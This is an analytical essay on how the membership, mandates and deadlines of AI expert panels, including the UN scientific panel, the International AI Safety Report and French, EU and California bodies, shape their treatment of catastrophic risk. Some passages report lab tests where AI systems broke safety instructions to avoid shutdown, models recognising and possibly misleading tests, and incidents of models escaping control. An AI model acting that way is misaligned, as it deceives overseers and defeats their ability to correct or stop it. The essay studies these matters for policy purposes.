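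### Who the forty are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* sorts members' backgrounds into core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact. Those categories don't show how many members come from each academic field, so the table uses different ones.

| Coded by | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Field of the member's main post, or of their published work if the post is managerial | 31 in computer science and related engineering, 9 in other fields |
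| Employer | Main employer at appointment, ignoring part-time university posts | About 6 at companies that build AI, most of the rest at universities or research institutes |
| View of catastrophe | A public estimate of the risk, or a clear public statement about how seriously to take it | Both co-chairs concerned, most of the others unknown |

The nine members from other fields are two physicists, a doctor, a lawyer, an economist, a philosopher, a journalist, a coastal scientist and a specialist in children and media. Someone else might classify two or three people differently, but computer science has about three-quarters of the seats, even though the UN asked for an interdisciplinary list. That share is slightly more than in the invented example, where proportional shares gave computer science 28 of 40 seats.

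However, the label "computer scientist" covers a wide range of interests. Anna Korhonen studies how AI handles different languages, Rita Orji studies how technology persuades people, and Aleksandra Korolova works on privacy and discrimination. Few of the 31 specialise in loss of control.

The members from industry work for companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models. Morse and colleagues' proposed ban on industry ties would have excluded them all. The UN instead requires members to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

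Co-chair Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, hasn't given a figure, but in a United Nations (2026) press release she called the risks to "our species" too high. Few of the other 38 members seem to have published an estimate, and guessing their opinions from their jobs would be unreliable. The members elected both co-chairs, so they chose at least one person already well known for worrying about AI.

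The UN's criteria had their most visible effect on geography. The forty members come from 37 countries, and eight of them (20%) are nationals of African countries, a far larger share than in Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI experts.

Members don't always work in their home countries, though. Mennatallah El-Assady, the Egyptian member, is a professor in Zurich, according to Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026). Korhonen represents Finland but works at Cambridge, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Orji, who is Nigerian, works in Canada. Corbera found a similar mismatch among the IPCC's authors.

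### What the panel found

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, five days before governments were due to discuss it in Geneva. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel calls its analysis "balanced", which it defines as evaluating data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. That standard applies to the text, and a panel with any mix of members could meet it or fail to.

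The panel finds that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, and could mislead the testers. The panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but its first example is novices using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology. The report doesn't use the word "extinction" or give a probability for any catastrophe.

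The panel has more numbers for present harms. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed over 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures across 38 countries in one year. Some harms occur because AI works badly in most languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

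Inequality is a theme throughout the report. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It argues that access to AI tools isn't enough, because countries that rely on foreign models can't inspect or fully adapt them.

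The panel also lists seven *evidence gaps*, areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up across an economy
- effects on jobs
- how much AI helps non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons
- environmental costs
- the effects of the global supply chain
- whether rules and other governance tools work
- how AI affects people and societies over time

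For example, employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.

### The floor of whose concern?

At the United Nations briefing that launched the report, Ressa said readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In her account, forty scientists who have to agree move toward the centre rather than toward the most alarming claim. The most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and only the minimum that everyone accepts survives.

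The co-chairs' statements partly support this. Ressa spoke of risks to the human species, which the report never mentions. At the briefing, Bengio spent several minutes on the possibility that AI will design ever better AI (recursive self-improvement). The report covers this in a short paragraph and attributes the expectation of faster progress to "some forecasters". The report would probably have been more alarming if the co-chairs had written it alone.

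It is harder to show that all forty members would go at least as far as the report does. The disclaimer allows members to disagree with individual points, so some may think parts of the report go too far.

How far above depends on the rule for consensus. Suppose each of the forty members would accept a warning up to a certain strength, with more worried members accepting stronger ones. If everyone has to accept the text, the least worried member sets the limit. If four people may dissent, the fifth least worried member sets it, and if a bare majority of 21 is enough, the 20th does. Ressa's description fits the first rule, while the disclaimer fits the second better. The panel hasn't published a threshold.

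The sourcing doesn't fit her account well either. If contested findings had needed the most evidence, the passages on loss of control should be among the best documented. The United Nations report's main paragraph on the subject cites nothing for its claims that the risk grows significantly as systems gain autonomy and that current oversight can't manage it. A later statement that methods for retaining control remain underdeveloped cites only a 2015 paper, which predates today's AI agents. The claims may well be true, and the report gives better evidence for some of them elsewhere, but the members who agreed to these sentences don't seem to have demanded much documentation.

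### Do the priorities mirror the members?

A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues argued that the report's emphasis on frontier AI (the most capable models) and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They said that unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgment or who happened to be on the panel. They didn't question those members' integrity. They disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel.

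They are right about frontier AI. The panel states that general-purpose systems are its main topic, and its findings begin with how fast those systems are progressing. The report also shows Bengio's influence. Its central idea is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. The panel takes this idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose production Bengio also chaired, and cites that series of reports in eight places. Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, says he "led the effort" with Ressa. Several other people from Mila contributed.

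Their complaint that the report says little about existing harms is much weaker. Of the report's eight general findings, two are mainly about capabilities and control, four are about who has AI and who benefits from it, and two are about disinformation and human rights. Only one of the seven chapters on particular domains mentions loss of control in its main takeaway, and that chapter also covers the environment. The word "catastrophic" appears twice in the report.

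The launch may partly explain the critics' impression. Ressa's three headlines for reporters were that the pace isn't slowing, power is concentrating, and control isn't guaranteed. Two of those are about frontier AI, so someone who heard only the headlines could reasonably expect it to dominate the report.

The report cites research by lesser-known panel members as well as the most famous ones, and the topics go beyond catastrophe. Nine members wrote or co-wrote at least 17 of its 386 references. Five have Bengio as an author. Three are by Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, and the report has a good deal on children's rights. Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai are co-authors of work on neglected languages, which the report covers at length. Bilal Mateen, the doctor, co-wrote a study of AI support for clinics in Kenya, and Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher, wrote a paper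 on AI and authoritarianism.

A Russian example is more telling. To show that AI works best when developers fit it to local conditions, the panel describes a health assistant that was 93% accurate, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The text doesn't name the assistant, but according to the reference it runs on GigaChat, the AI model made by Neznamov's employer, Sberbank. The panel also lists Sberbank's AI Journey conference alongside the international AI summits as a place where developers and governments talk. Neznamov may not have suggested either example, but a panel without a Russian member would probably have picked others.

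The panel's membership best explains the report's breadth and choice of examples. A panel with no specialist in children's use of media might have said less about chatbots and teenagers. The evidence that prominent members tilted the overall priorities toward catastrophe is weak. The seventeen self-citations are only about 4% of the references, and experts in a field can hardly avoid citing their own work.

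### The missing disagreement

Tucker and colleagues' other main criticism is that the report understates disagreement, though its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. This is their best point, and comparing two of the subjects the report covers supports it.

The United Nations report describes in detail the dispute over AI's economic effects. The forecasts range from an estimate that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel explains which assumptions make the forecasts differ, which could help a finance minister understand why economists disagree, and it cites Karger and colleagues on the main source of the dispute.

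The report has nothing similar on loss of control. It doesn't mention how widely AI researchers' estimates of the danger vary, or that some experts think the idea is mistaken. The subject also isn't among the seven evidence gaps, but the panel calls those gaps examples, so the omission may not be deliberate. Still, a reader could conclude that scientists are less sure about AI's effect on jobs than about the danger of losing control of it, which would surprise most people in the field.

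The report also documents the disagreement about AI's future less well than Bengio did when he presented it. At the launch, he said that the report "really hammers" how uncertain the technology's development is. Some researchers think that AI has reached a plateau, he said, although he saw no evidence for that, while others expect exponential progress to continue. But the chapter on trajectories gives a single sequence that runs from today's early agents to "self-improving agents" in the long term. It mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles but doesn't describe a plateau.

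A different set of members might not have fixed this. An outspoken skeptic might have insisted on a paragraph about the other view, or the panel might have settled on even vaguer wording. Some of the present members may be skeptics and may have said so in one of the 60 online meetings. The panel hasn't published records of those discussions, so outsiders can't tell whether any members disagreed about loss of control or whether their objections were cut in drafting.

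Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish meeting summaries, present competing views where members can't reach consensus, and state how strong the evidence is for each view. The panel could make these changes without changing its membership.

### The mandate, the deadline and the drafters

Other features of the panel could have produced the same report, and some of them explain more than membership does.

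The panel's mandate explains much of the report's breadth. The panel has to cover AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and the United Nations suggests topics that include open-source software, human oversight, human rights, and cultural and linguistic effects. The report covers all of these topics, with a separate box on open-source AI. Almost any forty experts given these instructions would have written about languages and human rights, though perhaps at less length.

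Because the mandate excludes military AI, the panel leaves out autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological risks. These are some of the most direct ways AI could kill large numbers of people, so the report covers catastrophe less than it might have. The exclusion may also give loss of control a larger share of what remains.

The deadline probably explains much of the weak sourcing. Ressa said that the members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote the report in about a month and a half. The report shows signs of haste. Two chapters define the same three terms about disinformation in almost the same words, and the reference list has several duplicates. The body of the report says that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The summary changes this to "over 60%", changes 1940 to 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States.

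One error may also be partly due to the panel's membership. The economics chapter reports a forecast that by 2030 AI will contribute about 1.2% a year to *total factor productivity*, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain. A footnote instead gives 1.2% as the forecast for all growth in total factor productivity, which would include some growth that would happen without AI. Leslie Teo of Singapore appears to be the panel's only economist, so few other members had the expertise to catch the mistake. But a panel with four economists might also have missed it in six weeks.

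The panel saved time by using earlier reports, but it also took on their priorities. Besides the safety reports that Bengio chaired, it draws heavily on Stanford University's AI Index, the research group Epoch AI, and publications by UN agencies and AI companies. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own products and then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The box on cybersecurity supports their objection, because much of it comes from Anthropic's own accounts of its Mythos model. The statement that AI writes 75% of developers' new code is based on a blog post by the head of one company, Google. Any panel would have had trouble avoiding such sources, because companies control access to their newest models.

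Three staff from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the report, and nine UN officials served as rapporteurs, five of them from UNESCO and the UN's human rights office. Nobody outside the panel knows how much the rapporteurs wrote, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. But if officials from these two agencies took notes and prepared text, that could help explain why human rights, education and culture get so much space in the report when about 31 of the panel's 40 members are computer scientists.

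The mandate seems to explain most of the range of topics, while members' expertise seems to explain many of the examples and some of the depth. The deadline and the need for consensus are the most likely reasons the text doesn't discuss disagreement. This ranking is a judgment based on the text. Testing it properly would require a second panel chosen in the same way, with the same instructions and the same few weeks.

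### Independent of whom?

Critics have also asked whether outsiders could have influenced the findings. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They also found no published declarations of members' interests. Under the UN's disclosure rule, members can disclose an interest to the UN without the public seeing it. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Publishing the UN panel's declarations would be an easy improvement, particularly since about six members are company employees.

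They were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. But the panel doesn't need the UN's approval.

At the launch, reporters were more bothered by what the panel wouldn't say. One asked why it hadn't recommended an international body to check new models before release. Another observed that describing climate science hadn't been enough to get governments to act. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. His answer supports keeping lobbyists and diplomats off the panel, but it doesn't settle which scientists should be on it, because choosing which risks to call "most pressing" also involves preferences.

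UN officials have sometimes claimed too much for the report. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, described the report's account of AI's unequal benefits as "independently verified". But the panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and it had no time to check other people's data. In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) treated the report largely as a step in international cooperation, with attention to consensus and implementation.

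The panel plans thematic briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and how well governance tools work. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. All forty members serve three-year terms, so that report should have nearly the same authors, and they should have much longer to draft it. If it covers the dispute over loss of control as fully as the current report covers the dispute over economic growth, the deadline probably explains why the current report left it out. If the dispute is still missing, there will be reason to suspect the consensus rule and the choice of members.

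## What did panels convened by governments conclude, and does membership explain it?

Panels convened by governments have mostly reached conclusions predictable from their members' known opinions. In spring 2024, a French commission that included Yann LeCun told readers not to be afraid of AI, while a team chaired by Yoshua Bengio treated loss of control as a question scientists still dispute. But the two groups also had different tasks, which alone could explain much of the difference.

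### Who has the last word on the International AI Safety Report?

Governments commissioned Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio has chaired every edition, and the British government provides much of the staff. The interim edition (2024) had 16 writers, 26 senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel of 32.

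Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one member of the advisory panel. Because each chose separately, nobody could balance the panel as a whole by field or opinion. Several nominees were civil servants. Bengio kept company representatives out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest, but Japan nominated someone from Sony.

The advisory panel gives the report its international standing but doesn't control the text. The writers had full discretion over the interim edition. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio took ultimate responsibility. No government could block any part of the text. The United States, which had a nominee in 2024, commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back it, but the report still came out. The opinions of Bengio and the writers could therefore have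 shaped the text more easily than those of the 30 countries' nominees.

The writers' employers give some idea of their leanings. By a rough count, eight of the 2026 edition's 33 writers worked at organisations that focus on the dangers or governance of advanced AI, such as SaferAI and Apollo Research. But the writers also included Sayash Kapoor, who has argued, together with the senior adviser Arvind Narayanan, that AI is a "normal technology". The other senior advisers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, to Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI's economic effects to be modest.

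In 2024 Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus among the advisory panel's 32 members and let them put any remaining objections on record. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did. Seoighe found the report's tone excessively negative, feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did, and wanted more on human rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. The silence of the other 31 is weak evidence that they agreed, because some may have had objections they didn't think worth recording.

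The interim report calls the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". Bengio's team judged the risk from systems at the time negligible. For future systems, they reported that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The 2026 edition has no section for panel members' objections, but it explains the dispute more fully. It cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they aren't. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Bengio led this report too, so his own opinions are a poor explanation for the UN panel's failure to describe the dispute.

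The International report's passages on loss of control present both sides without giving a probability. They therefore give little support to the obvious objection to the report's structure, which is that a single well-known concerned expert has the final say.

A chair may have more influence on which subjects a report covers. The interim edition had sections on 13 types of risk. The 2026 edition has eight, after dropping those on bias, the global AI divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and adding one on human autonomy. Loss of control went from one section in 13 to one in eight. Bengio explains that the narrower focus on "emerging risks" followed extensive consultation and complements the UN panel's broader work. Bias mostly disappeared because the report's scope had changed, not because anyone had found that AI systems discriminated less than in 2024.

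### France's commission and the same year's evidence

The French government set up its commission in September 2023 to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024). The economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot chaired it. The other 13 members included LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, France's best-known AI company. They also included a research director from Google DeepMind, a law professor, a trade unionist and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had advised Mistral. None of them seems to have been known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. The commission sorted its members' expertise into five areas, with one for sovereignty and competitiveness but none for AI safety.

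The commission finished its work in February 2024, and the interim International report appeared in May, so both groups could draw on much the same research.

| | French commission | Interim International report |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose how France can lead in AI | Assess the risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them |
| Today's AI | Will not lead to the end of humanity | Poses no significant risk of loss of control |
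| Future AI | An existential threat is hypothetical and may never materialise, but calls for vigilance | Experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible |
| Jobs | Effects generally favourable to employment | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses, partly or completely |
| Main output | 25 recommendations costing about €5 billion a year | A review of the evidence, with no spending plan |

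The two reports agree about the AI systems of 2024 but differ over how to treat future ones, where the commission's reasoning is thin. It dismisses the threat to humanity on the grounds that no AI yet surpasses people at everything, but most people who fear extinction from AI are worried about systems that don't exist yet. The commission also compares worries about AI to the old fear that fast trains would blind their passengers, though people have underestimated the dangers of other technologies, such as asbestos.

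The commission also confused two documents. It describes the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, but its footnote cites an open letter from March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. A member who took the statement seriously would probably have caught the mistake, so it is a small sign that the membership affected the text.

An English draft of *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report* makes a broader complaint, accusing the commission of disregarding many AI experts' opinions without any justification. The draft leaves the numbers of supporting experts and organisations blank, so it doesn't show how much support the complaint had. The accusation goes a little too far, since the commission mentions the experts' warning and gives a reason for setting it aside. But the commission's report doesn't explain why the experts were worried, so a minister who read only that report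 couldn't have judged whether their worries were justified.

A group asked how France could lead in AI was unlikely to say much about extinction, whoever belonged to it, so the report's position may not be due to LeCun and Mensch. The government presumably invited Mensch, the head of Mistral, because it wanted a plan for French industry. If so, the same political aim shaped both the mandate and the membership, and we can't tell from the report which mattered more.

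It is also unclear how many members held the commission's view. They gave the report their "general approval", and its recommendations represent a majority consensus, so some may have disagreed with parts of it. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, served on the commission and was also a senior adviser to the International report.

The commission supported oversight despite its doubts about extinction. It wanted France to develop the capacity to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, and it proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. Many concerned experts would support both proposals.

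### How the EU's expert group lost its red lines

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI is the one case here in which a member has publicly described how the text changed. The European Commission appointed the group in 2018 to draft ethics guidelines and advise on policy and investment. Only four of the 52 members were ethicists, according to Thomas Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of them. An investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, counted 26 members who represented business and 21 academics. (Its total of 56 probably includes people who joined later.)

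Counting panel members by employer may understate the influence of business. The same investigation found that many of the EU's expert advisers, including Luciano Floridi, had extensive funding ties to big technology companies. Floridi would be counted as an ethicist by discipline and an academic by employer, and neither count would show the funding.

The group assigned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define *red lines*, uses of AI that Europe should rule out. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that the two ran several workshops and drew up a list that included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

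According to Metzinger, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be deleted. Many industry representatives, along with other members who wanted a "positive vision", then also insisted on removing the term "red lines". The group's guidelines, published in April 2019, used the term "critical concerns" instead. A few weeks before publication, in slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) had already called the guidelines strongly industry-dominated.

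The softening affected catastrophic risk as well as present harms. Uncontrollable AI is close to what the International report calls loss of control. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, but none of it reached the final version (Häggström 2019). The published guidelines mention superintelligence only in a footnote, which adds that many people consider such concerns unrealistic.

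Others were less critical. Group member Fanny Hidvegi worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now supported the guidelines' values and objectives but called the guidelines only a first step because they were voluntary. Metzinger was not proud of the compromise but still called it the best in the world on the subject. Some of the red lines were later included in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring.

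A year after the guidelines, two of the group's ethicists accused the European Commission of failing to listen to its own experts when it wrote its plans for AI policy, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. If they were right, a better-balanced group might have produced stronger guidelines only for the Commission to ignore them.

Metzinger's story is better evidence about membership than a comparison of two finished reports, because he identifies who asked for which change. It is still the account of a member who lost the argument, but other members also gave AlgorithmWatch accounts of industry lobbying that partly support it. Bergmann worked for a company and helped write the red lines, so the dispute wasn't simply industry against ethics. A group with fewer business members might also have dropped the word "non-negotiable" to get everyone's agreement.

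### California's report from an unlikely source

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He then asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a mathematician who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

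In its final report in June 2025, the group warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. Someone might have expected it to play down the danger, because Li had publicly opposed the bill and had founded an AI company. The group was unsure whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but argued that the consequences of doing nothing would be very serious if they are. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents.

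This is only modest evidence against the idea that a panel's conclusions simply follow from its leaders' past positions, because a person can oppose a particular bill and still take the danger seriously. The group's recommendations were also milder than the bill's requirements, as one would expect from appointees of the governor who had vetoed the bill.

The California report isn't fully independent of the International one either. Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford, helped to write the California report and the 2024 and 2026 editions of the International report. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, worked on the California report and the 2026 edition. Because of this overlap, agreement between the reports is weaker evidence for their conclusions.

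### The EU's scientific panel and who qualifies for it

The EU's newest panel has the most detailed selection rules of these panels. Its 60 members advise the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose AI and can formally warn it about *systemic risks*, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

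The European Commission's *Selection criteria and composition of the scientific panel* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and requires a mix of disciplines. Each country in the EU and the associated European trade areas must have one to three members, and at least 80% of the panel must come from those countries, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members need a doctorate or equivalent experience and must be independent of every AI provider, according to Sorbonne Université's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*. The European Commission (2025) also promised in its call for candidates to publish members' declarations of interests. Critics of the UN panel could not find such declarations for its members.

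None of these rules covers candidates' opinions of AI risk, but experts concerned about it are prominent on the panel. The European Commission lists among the members Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of the model-testing organisation METR. The members chose as chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on existential risk for more than a decade.

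The selection criteria probably helped produce this membership. The Commission wanted people who knew about model evaluation, systemic risks and ways to reduce them, and these subjects tend to attract researchers who are worried about AI. So a panel can lean toward one viewpoint even though its rules mention only expertise and independence.

The limit of three members per country didn't prevent the panel from including five people with ties to one research centre. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are on the panel. They are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so each counts toward a different country's limit. The UN's rules, by contrast, allowed at most two people from any one affiliation.

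It's too early to judge the panel's conclusions. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which models had escaped control, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI that improves itself. The meeting is weak evidence about the effect of membership, because the incidents had already happened and the panel exists to warn about such things. Still, a panel with more skeptics might have been slower to discuss these subjects.

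The same autumn, the United States set up a body that is harder to compare with the others because it is a government task force, not an assessment panel. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. President Trump did not name scientists among the groups to be consulted. The task force's make-up may affect US policy, but it can't show how the choice of experts affects a scientific judgment.

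### Mandate, membership and date all point the same way

The table lists the five expert panels in order of date.

| Panel | What the convener wanted | Who was on it | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Ethics guidelines and investment advice | Nearly half from business | Left superintelligence to a footnote |
| French commission, March 2024 | A plan for France to lead in AI | A leading skeptic and several people from AI companies | Called it hypothetical |
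| International report, May 2024 | An assessment of AI's risks | A concerned chair, with writers and advisers of varied opinions | Called it contested but worth examining |
| California group, 2025 | Workable safeguards for frontier models | Three academic leaders, one of whom had opposed a safety bill | Called it uncertain but costly to ignore |
| EU scientific panel, 2026 | Advice and warnings about systemic risk | Many concerned experts | Held a special meeting on loss of control |

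Membership predicts the last column fairly well, but so does the convener's request. The date does too, since the later panels took catastrophe more seriously. There are only five panels, and these three factors mostly change together, so nobody can separate their effects by comparing the finished reports.

The date matters because the evidence changed. In March 2024 the French commission wrote that generative AI didn't seem to make biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did, citing a test by the research organisation RAND. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by 2025 several developers were adding safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The same French members might have written a different paragraph a year later.

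The sponsor matters because it picks the members, sets their task and receives the report. Britain appointed Bengio just after hosting a summit on AI safety. France wanted an AI industry, and Newsom needed an alternative to a bill he had vetoed. Even if the members wrote exactly what they believed, each sponsor would still have influenced the conclusions by choosing people whose beliefs suited the task.

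Scope and working methods seem to have mattered more than who was in charge in two comparisons where leadership stayed roughly the same. The International report kept its chair and sponsor between 2024 and 2026, but its scope changed and about half of its risk topics disappeared. Bengio helped to lead both the International report and the UN panel, yet only the International report describes the dispute over loss of control. Membership may also explain these differences, because most of the International report's writers changed between 2024 and 2026, and the UN panel had 39 other members with their own opinions.

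The best evidence that membership affected the panels' conclusions comes from details that their mandates can't easily explain. The French commission's economic mandate explains why it wrote so little about extinction, but not why it cited the wrong document for the most famous extinction warning or answered fears about future AI with facts about present AI. Similarly, a group writing ethics guidelines had good reason to include red lines, but Metzinger describes particular members who wanted them removed.

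On this evidence, whether a report discusses catastrophe at length probably depends mostly on what the convener asked for. The panel's membership then affects how fairly and carefully the report treats the subject. This effect of membership is consistent with controlled studies of medical panels and courts, in which changing the members changed the results. Those studies show that such effects are common, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effects were in Paris or Brussels.

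### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the effect of membership, a convener would have to give several panels the same written mandate, sponsor, evidence, deadline and rule for approving the text. Some panels would consist mostly of concerned experts and the others mostly of skeptics. Nobody could serve on two panels, or advise one and write for another, whereas at least ten of the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel also contributed to the 2026 International report as chair, writer, adviser or reviewer. Readers who didn't know which panel had written which report would then score how likely and how serious each report made catastrophe seem.

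The convener would also need more than one panel of each kind, because panels differ by chance. Suppose membership has no effect and no two reports get the same score. With one panel of each kind, the concerned panel would still write the more worried report half the time. With two of each kind, the concerned panels would write the two most worried reports one time in six, because four panels can form six pairs and each pair is equally likely to write them. The table extends the calculation.

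| Panels of each kind | Chance that every concerned panel outscores every skeptical one by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 70 |

The first row of this table contrasts France with the International report. The panel with the leading skeptic expressed less worry in its report, but chance alone would produce that result half the time, even if the two panels had been given the same task.

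Three panels of each kind would be enough to meet the usual scientific standard of about one in 20. If each had 15 members, like the French commission, the experiment would need 90 experts, fewer than the 100 or more who contributed to the 2026 International report. It would be harder to find a government willing to appoint three panels that it expected to disagree with.
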